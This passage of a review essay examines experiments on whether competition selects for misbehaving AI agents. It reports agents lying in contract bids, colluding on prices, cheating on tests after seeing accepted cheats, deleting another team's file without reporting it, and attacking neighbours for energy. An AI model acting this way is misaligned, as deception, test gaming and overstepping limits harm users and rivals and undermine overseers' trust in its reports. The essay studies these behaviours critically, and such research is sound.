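All the agents in a run used the same model, and the results after ten generations differed greatly between models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of five runs. With GPT-4o, average wealth fell in all five. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved for a while and then declined sharply. Vallinder and Hughes also tried letting agents spend their own resources to reduce a partner's. Claude agents did this in 0.06 per cent of encounters and tended to end up richer than without the option, while Gemini agents did it in 14 per cent and ended up poorer.

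This counts against the strongest version of the structural claim, since the same survival rules led to more cooperation with one model and less with another. But the experiment had no neutral condition. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so the trend may reflect how each model rewrites advice rather than which agents survived. The agents also knew that only the best half would continue, so they could respond to that directly. No run mixed models, so a generous Claude agent never had to compete with a stingy GPT-4o agent.

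*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest of that kind. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote hundreds of strategies for three games, half under instructions to be selfish and half under instructions to serve the group. In one game, players could pay into a common fund. In another, they could contribute to preventing a disaster, which required half of them to contribute. In the third, they harvested a shared stock that would run out if they took too much. A population of 512 simulated users then played the strategies against each other, and users who earned less tended to copy the model and instruction of those who earned more. The table gives results after 2,000 generations, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible total to the best.

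| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 60% | 89% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 82% | 91% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 44% | 81% | 91% | 15% |

Selfishness became dominant in large groups even though the pressure to copy higher earners was mild. Users copied someone with the greatest possible earnings advantage 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone who had earned the same. Selfishness did better in large groups partly because the common fund doubles what players put in and shares it equally, so a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also sometimes made up entirely of cooperative agents, which then earn more than most. If half the users are cooperative, this happens in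 one in sixteen groups of four, but practically never in a group of 64.

The models behaved differently under the same instructions. In the common fund game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies still did fairly well, because those strategies often contributed. GPT's selfish strategies drove welfare almost to the minimum. Yet in groups of 64, users with a selfish GPT agent ended up as 65 per cent of the population, and those with a selfish Gemini agent as only 16 per cent. Users mostly abandoned the model that training had made more restrained. This is good evidence for the population version of the structural claim, at least where agents are anonymous and nobody can exclude a free rider. Willis and colleagues suggest that reputations or communication might change the result.

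The outcome also depends on whom users compare themselves with. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) applies selection to games in which language models contribute towards avoiding a shared loss. When the whole population played in one group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to the rest of its group. With the risk set at 0.9, groups reached their target in 47 per cent of games under this selection, against 76 per cent when models were chosen at random. When the population grew to seven or eight agents, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. This result did not hold under weak selection or when one of the candidate models was missing. In a single group, an agent that contributes less always does better than the others, even if its choice leaves the whole group worse off, and much the same applies to six retailers that copy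 only each other.

### Retraining on whatever won

El and Zou fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, each of whom commented on the messages and picked one. The training also included the reasoning the model had written before each winning message. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

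After text feedback, the models won between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of contests against their original versions. An automated judge looked for harmful content in messages about products, candidates and stories that had not come up in training. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after text feedback, with the relative change in brackets.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
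|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populism in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Encouraging harm on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% | 1.37% (+40%) |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% | 5.53% (−29%) |

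Relative figures can make small changes look large. When El and Zou trained Qwen only on winning messages, misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose by 57 per cent, but this was a rise from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent of pitches. That is about 9 pitches in 1,024 rising to about 15, which could easily be chance. The model also won only 50.08 per cent of its sales contests, so it gained almost nothing by misleading anyone. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

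The rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts before training to 49 after, is much harder to dismiss. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the figure in its source was at least 78. But Llama's disinformation fell under both training methods, even though its posts became more popular. The two models' rates started far apart and both ended at about 5 per cent. That is what we would expect if competition overrode their original training, but on most of the other measures the gap between them stayed about the same or widened.

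Results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts rather than by biographies. The models' winning margins were mostly larger, but harmful content rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons, compared with 18 for the first audience. Populism and misrepresentation still increased in every case, while disinformation in elections didn't change on average. Human participants preferred the retrained Llama's sales pitch in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated result.

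Both models got worse despite their earlier training and instructions to stay truthful. However, most messages still had none of the problems the judge looked for, and the retraining was mild, with a single pass through about a thousand examples. The experiment lacked a control model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages, which would have shown how much of the change came from selecting winning messages and how much from fine-tuning itself. Developers can block some of this retraining. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election content, though they found no comparable restriction on sales content.

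*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) includes a better control. The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Each model played two-player games against itself, and the researchers rewarded each player for its own earnings. Models from every family ended up playing greedily in all three games.

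In one of the games, two players divide ten coins. They each draw rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get shares in proportion to their requests. Players who always leave the coins to whoever values them more earn 50 a round on average. If both always ask for everything, they average 27.5. When only one player always asks for everything, that player averages 52.5 and the considerate one 25, so the greedy player gains 2.5 and the partner loses 25.

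The retrained models became greedy but stayed honest, each telling the other which hand it held and then asking for all ten coins. Piche and colleagues did see deception when they trained a model against a fixed opponent, GPT-OSS-120B. The model in training sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and its opponent accepted the claim.

When the researchers rewarded players for their combined earnings instead, the same kind of training produced cooperation, with average earnings of 49.9, so fine-tuning doesn't by itself make models greedy. But a greedy opponent could easily exploit these cooperative agents. A third method, Advantage Alignment, also takes into account how a player's choices affect its opponent and how well the player has been doing lately. Most Qwen agents trained this way cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones, although two of the eight training runs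 still produced greedy agents. When Piche and colleagues trained a new model to earn as much as it could from one of these agents, it learned to cooperate.

Different training rules produced different agents under the same payoffs in these games, so competition did not lead to one fixed result. The models' earlier training made little difference. A developer's values may therefore survive retraining only if whoever retrains the model wants to keep them. Rival firms would struggle to use Advantage Alignment, since it requires information about the other player's payoffs during training. When the researchers tried it on Olmo, a model from another family, without adjusting the settings, all three runs failed.

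### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also learn from defeat without any change to its weights. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both terms. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. After a session, the agent learns whether it won, reflects on what it could have done better, and rewrites its own instructions once.

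The six models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Even when their instructions didn't mention deception, they made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before any rewriting and in 90 to 98 per cent afterwards. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose more, for example from 64 to 78 per cent for GPT-5 and from 36 to 48 per cent for Grok 4. The models' training did little to prevent deception even before the rewriting, so the experiment is better evidence that competitive bidding elicits deception than that adapting to competition creates it.

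Ying and colleagues report that GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, but this is hard to interpret. The client was supposed to name one of two bidders as the winner, so their win rates should add up to 100 per cent. Before the rewriting, however, the first bidder won about 6 per cent of sessions on average and the second about 2 per cent. Some of the deception figures are also puzzling. If a session has only one turn, the share of sessions with a lie and the share of turns with a lie must be equal, but for Qwen they are 88 and 52 per cent.

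The researchers also tried steering the rewriting towards honesty or deception. These tests used three models and ten scenarios, and the agents had permission to lie throughout. Gemini agents advised not to lie won every contract, though an automated auditor still found falsehoods in about 40 per cent of their turns. In nine new scenarios, Qwen agents won 67 per cent of contracts after honest advice and all of them after deceptive advice. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers better to new tasks. That seems plausible where nobody checks whether the winner delivers, but it may not be true where clients remember which agents failed to deliver.

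They also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once nearly everyone uses it, a rare alternative can't spread. The experiment doesn't test this, because no population of agents reproduced and each agent rewrote its instructions only once. A useful control would have let agents rewrite their instructions after sessions with no rival, or after learning a result the researchers had picked at random.

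Firms may also leave the rewriting of their agents' instructions to a separate program that compares many results. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tried this with pairs of GPT-5.2 agents that set prices for competing products. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but each saw the other's prices. After every round of simulated markets, another copy of the model revised a set of instructions that both sellers shared, to raise their total profit. This copy was told not to use the instructions to pass secrets between the sellers.

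The sellers charged more than the competitive price even before any revision. Three rounds of revision made their prices steadier and brought each seller's profit closer to what it would earn under a monopoly, though their total profit didn't rise significantly. The revised instructions advised keeping a stable discount relative to the other seller and avoiding identical prices. The same behaviour appeared in markets the program hadn't seen.

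Both sellers always had the same instructions, so this wasn't selection between rivals. It is closer to what might happen if two shops bought their pricing agents from one vendor, which then tuned them on the combined results. To find out whether competition leads to collusion, Tian would have had to give each seller its own instructions and revise them for that seller's profit alone. Even then, steady high prices would not show that either agent had sought power.

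### Why these experiments could miss power-seeking

In most of these experiments, an agent would have had little use for power. Pilgrim's agents could save money but couldn't buy anything with it. The players who divided coins started each round with ten new ones, however many they had won before. A bidder that won a contract gained no advantage in the next auction. An agent that gathers resources or access usually benefits later, so selection can favour the habit only if gains carry over, as they did for the retailer whose agent tied up its rivals' stock. The donation game came closest to meeting this condition, since wealthier agents had more to spend on punishing others, but getting rich was also the task the researchers had set.

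*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation with more opportunities to gain power, in which agents could hoard resources and attack each other to survive. The attacks stopped when all the agents survived and competed for mates instead. But the agents had no extra training, and the paper attributes their behaviour to what the underlying model had already learned. This result is therefore better evidence that the agents responded to incentives than that competition selected among them.

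Azarm and colleagues measured power-seeking directly, but their agents had no competitors. The measure caught every case in which models were explicitly told to seek power. Researchers could combine it with a market like the one Pilgrim and colleagues built. Agents would administer computers for money, access gained in one task would make later tasks easier, and owners would copy the top earners. The experiment would need several models with different values, and a neutral condition.

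The experiment would also need to be much larger. If 2 per cent of tasks involved power-seeking and each agent did one task per round, the last round of ten runs with twenty agents each would produce only about four cases. Giving every agent a hundred tasks per round would raise that to about 400, enough to tell whether power-seeking was becoming more common.

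## Experiments that put different models under the same rules

Several recent experiments had models from different developers compete under the same rules, and the models usually behaved very differently. This suggests that competition alone doesn't determine how AI agents behave. However, the experiments mostly measured lying, cheating and attacks in artificial settings, so they provide better evidence about how training affects behavior in general than about how it affects power-seeking.

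### A year of running vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation maintained by Andon Labs, typically has four agents running rival vending machine businesses at one location. Each starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and goes out of business if it misses ten daily payments in a row. Over a simulated year, the agents order stock, set prices and watch what their rivals charge. They can also email one another and transfer money or goods. They are instructed to run their businesses profitably, with no instructions for or against honesty or collusion.

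In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails that 13 models sent each other in 20 of these simulated years. They call an email misaligned if it contains a threat, manipulation, a false factual claim, or a proposal to coordinate prices or divide customers. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 told Gemini 3 Pro that several operators were discussing common prices, such as $3.00 for water, and invited it to join them.

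Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the emails according to a fixed codebook, and ordinary software then checked factual claims against the simulation's records. Together they labelled 12.6 per cent of the emails misaligned. Every simulated year had some, but the rate ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent across the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself as judge.

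The models sent between 21 and 469 emails each, and for a model that sent only 21, one more misaligned email raises the rate by almost five percentage points. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole range of misalignment rates. If a model with 21 emails had a true rate of 12.6 per cent and its emails were independent of each other, it would reach 38 per cent only about three times in a thousand.

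The models also faced different rivals, which seems to have mattered. If at least one of a rival's last five emails to an agent was misaligned, the odds that the agent's next email to that rival was misaligned were 1.65 times as high. That would raise a 12.6 per cent chance of misalignment to about 19 per cent. When Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, the odds were 1.42 times as high. This effect is much smaller than the gap between the two most extreme models, though a gap between extremes will always look large.

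Agents that were low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email. This result is less certain, because when other language models judged the emails, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. An exploratory breakdown linked low stock to manipulation but not to false claims. Pressing a rival for goods is probably the closest these emails come to power-seeking, although an agent with empty machines arguably needs the goods for its task.

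The odds of misconduct fell by about 10 per cent every 30 days, or roughly three-quarters over the year. The bankruptcy of badly behaved agents can't fully explain this, because individual agents also behaved better over time. They may have tested their rivals early on and then settled into a routine. In any case, a year of competition did not gradually weaken their trained restraint.

Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.07) between misconduct and capability, which they measured by how much profit each model made when it ran a business alone. With only twelve models, though, the true correlation could be moderately positive or negative. If more capable models did behave worse, firms that chose agents for their earnings would also be selecting for misconduct. Profit in a market with rivals would be a better measure for testing this, since owners would see that profit when choosing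 between agents.

### Why the vending machines can't show that competition caused the misconduct

The same twelve models made an average of $3,076 when they ran a business alone and $1,447 when they had rivals. Li and colleagues compared profits and how long the businesses survived, but not misconduct. An agent without rivals still writes to suppliers, so counting false claims to suppliers in both settings would have been a useful test. Without such a comparison, the study can't show that competition caused any of the misconduct.

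Some of the misconduct may have been carelessness that would have happened anyway. About two-thirds of the misaligned emails were false factual claims. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of these, and their main judge found no stated intention to mislead in any of them. It found clear bad intent in 33 of 87 other misaligned emails, mostly proposals to collude. Agents could have checked all 137 of their false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73 per cent of cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. Excluding all false claims lowers the overall rate from 12.6 to 4.4 per cent.

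Yet agents kept 57 per cent of the promises to transfer money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 32 per cent of those in neutral ones.

One of the researchers, who had also written the codebook, labelled 50 emails by hand. The classifier missed three of the seven that this person considered misaligned and wrongly flagged one of the other 43. Two AI judges from other developers produced overall rates of 11.5 and 10.4 per cent and ranked the models in much the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact rates. However, all three judges gave identical verdicts on the 50 test emails, so they may tend to make the same mistakes.

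Eugene Soltes, Lukas Petersson and Harper Jung also used these simulations in *Robber bots* (2026), which presents individual cases of misconduct without estimating how common they are. Such cases can show what agents sometimes do, but not whether one model does it more than another.

### How models respond to a teammate's cheating

In the vending simulations, agents that received misaligned emails may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. Vaid (2026) avoided this problem in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* by controlling which agents saw misconduct. The agents were teammates rather than rivals. Each had a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to get past the tests, and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

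The agents could open a record of their teammates' work, in which Vaid planted different numbers of cheats that the automatic checker had accepted. The table shows what share of agents then cheated.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

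One bad example had a large effect on all three models. In a similar experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

As the pressure increased, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three GPT models stayed between 32 and 38 percentage points, and with Claude included it would widen. If the environment overrode training, the models should have become more alike. The pressure here came from an example and official approval, so rivalry might still have a different effect.

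A model that resists in one experiment may not resist in another. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid tested different versions, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that all of a developer's models behave the same way.

### How often models cheat on ordinary tasks

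Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares how often 20 models cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For some of the models, the table gives the average share of runs in which they cheated. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

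| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Google's models cheated at rates from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so knowing the developer doesn't always help predict how much a model will cheat. Li and colleagues similarly found that, in the vending emails, model versions from the same developer differed much more than the developers' averages did.

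These rates measure cheating, which is different from power-seeking. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. This harmed the other team but gave the agent no extra resources or access. Some boundary-crossing could count as power-seeking, such as an agent giving itself permissions its task didn't need, but the overall rate doesn't separate out such cases. The two traits may not go together either. In the SysAdmin tests, which did measure power-seeking, an earlier and smaller Grok model had a rate of zero.

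Testers also define and detect cheating differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as any action that goes outside a task's permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. Comparing models within one tester's results is therefore more reliable than comparing rates between testers.

Gray Swan's results show how much the models differ before any competition begins. Because Gray Swan tests agents on ordinary tasks, we can't infer from these results how the models would behave with rivals.

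### Agents that could kill for energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) gives models a clearer opportunity to take resources from others. It adapts Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. In this version, the agents are language models that spend energy whether they move or stay put, and die when it runs out. Each can share energy with a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The basic instructions explain these rules but give the agents no goal.

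In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. Staying still used one unit per step, so killing the other agent could prolong survival only a little. In a separate test, a single agent was told to collect treasure, but the only route crossed poison that would soon kill it. The table shows how often each model attacked or shared in the first test and how often it followed the instruction in the second.

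| Model | Attacked | Shared | Went for the treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

Five of the eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked, which is evidence against the idea that scarcity makes every agent ruthless. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half its trials, which doesn't fit Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive.

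The results also cast doubt on the idea that a single survival instinct explains the models' behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour half the time but always went for the treasure when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away but usually avoided the poison. An agent may avoid poison only because it can't deliver treasure if it is dead, as in Russell's example of the coffee robot.

All these percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials per model. With so few trials, the difference between GPT-4o and a model that never attacked is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the Gemini models and the others could be. The wording of the instructions may matter as much as the model. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence saying the agent was playing a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's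 stayed at 50.

Killing a neighbour for its energy is closer to power-seeking than cheating on a test is. But the agents had no assigned task, so there was no standard for judging whether they took too much. The instructions also listed killing as an available action, whereas a purchasing agent would have to come up with hoarding on its own.

### What happens when models compete to be copied

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) added selection to an experiment of this kind. They ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. In most tournaments, two copies each of an OpenAI model and a Google model competed with two copies each of ten simple programs.

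After every agent had played every other, each strategy's number of copies was multiplied by the square of its score relative to the average. A strategy that scored 40 per cent above average roughly doubled its numbers, and strategies that scored below average lost copies. The models were instructed to maximise their total score.

The two language models differed most when each match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round, with Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperating in 2 per cent of its moves and GPT-4o-mini in 96 per cent. Defection is the better choice in such a short game. Against an opponent who cooperates until betrayed and then defects for good, always cooperating earns 4 points on average and always defecting earns about 5.3.

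| Copies in the population | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| The other nine programs | 18 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Suspicious Tit for Tat defects first and then copies its opponent's last move. By the fourth phase, only it and Gemini remained in the population. Both open by defecting, so they must have earned about 1 point a round in nearly every match, instead of the 3 they would have earned by cooperating. Selecting the strategies that did best against others had left the survivors with lower scores.

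Both models had the same rules and instructions, so the difference in how they played came from their training. The rules then determined which of them survived. This result fits the population version of the structural claim, but it comes from a single run with two small, now old models. Defecting also gave an agent no lasting control over anyone, and an agent that defected was arguably following its instructions.

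Models that cooperate about equally often can also differ in how they respond to defection. In a tournament that had longer matches and included Claude 3 Haiku, all three language models cooperated in between 92 and 96 per cent of their moves. But after a round in which they cooperated and their opponent defected, Gemini cooperated again only 9 per cent of the time, GPT-4o-mini 47 per cent and Claude 63 per cent. Each model started with four copies, and Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o-mini with three. Claude did better than GPT-4o-mini despite being more forgiving, so selection did not simply favour less forgiving models.

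### Differences between models as raw material for selection

The differences between models are strong evidence that the environment doesn't determine how every agent behaves. A retailer choosing an agent today could greatly reduce the risk that its agent cheats by picking one model over another. But these differences also make selection possible, because competition can favor a behavior only if models differ in it.

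Selection would favour different models depending on what buyers notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each finish 70 out of 100 jobs, and that one of them passes off another 20 as finished. If firms adopt models in proportion to the number of jobs that appear finished, the cheating model's odds of being chosen rise by a factor of 90/70 each round, taking it from 10 per cent of the market to more than half in nine rounds. If firms instead discover half the fakes, and subtract two finished jobs for each one they discover, the cheating model's score falls to 60, below the honest model's 70, and it loses market share.

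A public ranking like Gray Swan's could help buyers notice cheating, and so make competition select against it. A similar ranking would help less against power-seeking that harms only a buyer's rivals.

Developers could also limit selection by reducing how much models differ in power-seeking. In Price's equation, the covariance that drives selection can't exceed the standard deviation of the trait times the standard deviation of relative success. If every model had a power-seeking rate between 0 and 1 per cent, choosing among models could never push the average above 1 per cent. But firms would still write different system prompts, and GPT-4o's response to one extra sentence suggests that prompts alone could restore much of the variation.

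## Experiments that put the same models under different rules

Neorealists expect actors to compete wherever nobody can enforce agreements, while constructivists expect their behavior to depend on how they have come to see each other. Researchers can test both predictions on language models by changing the rules while keeping the model the same.

### A security dilemma under four sets of rules

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* reports 320 games that Maxim Chupilkin of the University of Oxford ran with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The agents received only a ranking of the outcomes, from best to worst: attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while holding back.

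In the basic version, two copies of a model played each other without knowing how long the game would last. Each of the other versions added either a third agent, an announcement that the game would last exactly ten periods, or a public log of messages. Each model played each version twenty times. The table shows the share of games that ended in an attack, with the figures for each model calculated from the differences Chupilkin reports.

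| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

No version of the game had an enforcer, so anarchy alone can't explain why attacks were much more common in some versions than in others. It also can't explain why GPT-5 attacked in nearly every basic game and Claude Sonnet in none. That difference between the models counts against the strongest form of the structural claim.

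When the agents knew when the game would end, however, the differences between the models disappeared. In the last period there is no future cooperation to protect, so attacking is the better choice whatever the other agent does. If both agents will attack in the tenth period, restraint in the ninth gains them nothing, and the same reasoning leads back to the first period. Of the 80 games with a known end, 60 finished in that period. The models converged, as we would expect if the environment could override training, but competition had not become any harsher. Every version of the game stopped after ten periods at most, and the only change was whether the agents knew this.

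The result with three agents fits Waltz's view that competition among several powers is harder to manage than competition between two. With a third agent, the share of agents that attacked rose from 49 to 62 per cent, so the increase in attacks was not only due to there being more agents that could start one.

The timing of the attacks makes it doubtful that the effect of messages supports constructivists, although it seems to. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period, and all but one of the attacks in the basic version and the version with messages came in the first. The difference in attacks between the versions therefore arose almost entirely before any agent had read a message. The prospect of talking may have made the agents more hopeful, or the mention of messages may have suggested cooperation to them. Wendt's two actors build trust by responding to each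 other's gestures, but that process made no difference in most of these games.

The models knew they were in a game because the prompt called it a "repeated strategic game", and many of their private notes used textbook terms. Reasoning backwards from the end appeared in 27 per cent of the notes when the models knew which period was last, and in 1 per cent in the basic version. Game theory textbooks cover this problem, so the models may have recalled the answer instead of working it out. A disguised version would help show which they did. For example, two purchasing agents could share a supplier for ten weeks, with outcomes ranked in the same way but no mention of games or attacks.

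An attack in this experiment is also weak evidence of power-seeking. It was one of only two moves, the instructions ranked it best against a peaceful opponent, and it ended the game, so the attacker had nothing left to control.

### Fighting for food and competing for mates

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Ivan Pasichnyk placed sixteen copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a grid where they could gather food, trade, train or attack. Each agent used a fixed amount of food per turn and died if it ran out. Attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of actions. In another version, eight agents could propose reproduction and the other eight could accept or refuse, and no agent attacked.

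Pasichnyk attributes the peace in the version with mates to a gentler kind of pressure. But agents in that version spent 2 units per turn on food, and agents in the other version attacked most often when they spent the same amount.

| Version | Food cost per turn | Trades | Attacks | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 2 | 11 | 76 | 60 |
| Survival, repeated | 2 | 12 | 85 | 60 |
| Survival | 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 |
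| Survival | 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 |
| Survival | 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 |
| Survival | 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 |
| Mates | 2 | 6 | 0 | 40 |

The number of attacks fell as food became more costly, mainly because the agents died sooner. Attacks also fell as a share of all actions, from about 12 or 13 per cent at the lowest cost to 9 per cent at the highest. Greater scarcity therefore didn't make these agents more aggressive, and up to a point it made them trade more.

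The version with mates also had a smaller grid, different software and a new option to send messages. An attack used one token and reproduction used three or five, so agents may have avoided fighting to save tokens for mating, which would be a response to incentives. Claude may also have drawn on what it had read about courtship, and one run isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Neither version had a government, so if the new roles did bring peace, that would favour constructivists. Killing a rival leaves more food for the survivors, which makes these attacks closer to power-seeking than those in Chupilkin's games, but the agents had no assigned task that the attacks could go beyond.

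### Price collusion in mixed markets

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of a DeepSeek model sell the same product for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents set prices without talking to each other. Two competing sellers should charge about $1.47, while a monopolist would charge $1.92. The researchers told "patient" agents to value future profits highly and "short-sighted" ones to care only about the current round. Each row of the table averages ten runs.

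| Sellers | Price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

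Differences in patience or information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. A patient agent and a simple trial-and-error learning program also failed to settle on a stable high price.

The evidence that more sellers break up collusion is weaker than it looks, because all the percentages are relative to the competitive price for two sellers, even when there are more. According to the paper's demand formula, competition among five sellers would lower the price to about $1.31, so the $1.51 they charged was still about 15 per cent above the competitive price.

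Keppo and colleagues leave open whether the agents reasoned about prices or retrieved what they had read, since customers pay the same either way. Their smaller experiment with GPT-5-mini suggests that incentives do not fully explain the prices. Two patient copies charged $2.31, although the demand formula implies that each would have earned about 40 per cent more at the monopoly price. Two short-sighted copies charged $1.05, barely above the cost of $1, although either could have earned more by raising its price. The model seems to have been acting out the roles of a patient seller and an aggressive one.

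Market rules can also change who benefits. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), Chupilkin gave four models the same goods to trade under five sets of rules. When sellers posted prices that buyers could only accept or refuse, buyers got 84 per cent of the gains. When buyers posted the prices, they got only 14 per cent. In both cases, the agents that set the price gave most of the gains away, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive to exploit power. Changing the rules also changed which model did best. Gemini achieved all the possible gains when a central system matched sealed offers, but only 35 per cent in a continuous auction, where Claude Sonnet achieved 81 per cent.

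### Fines and written prohibitions

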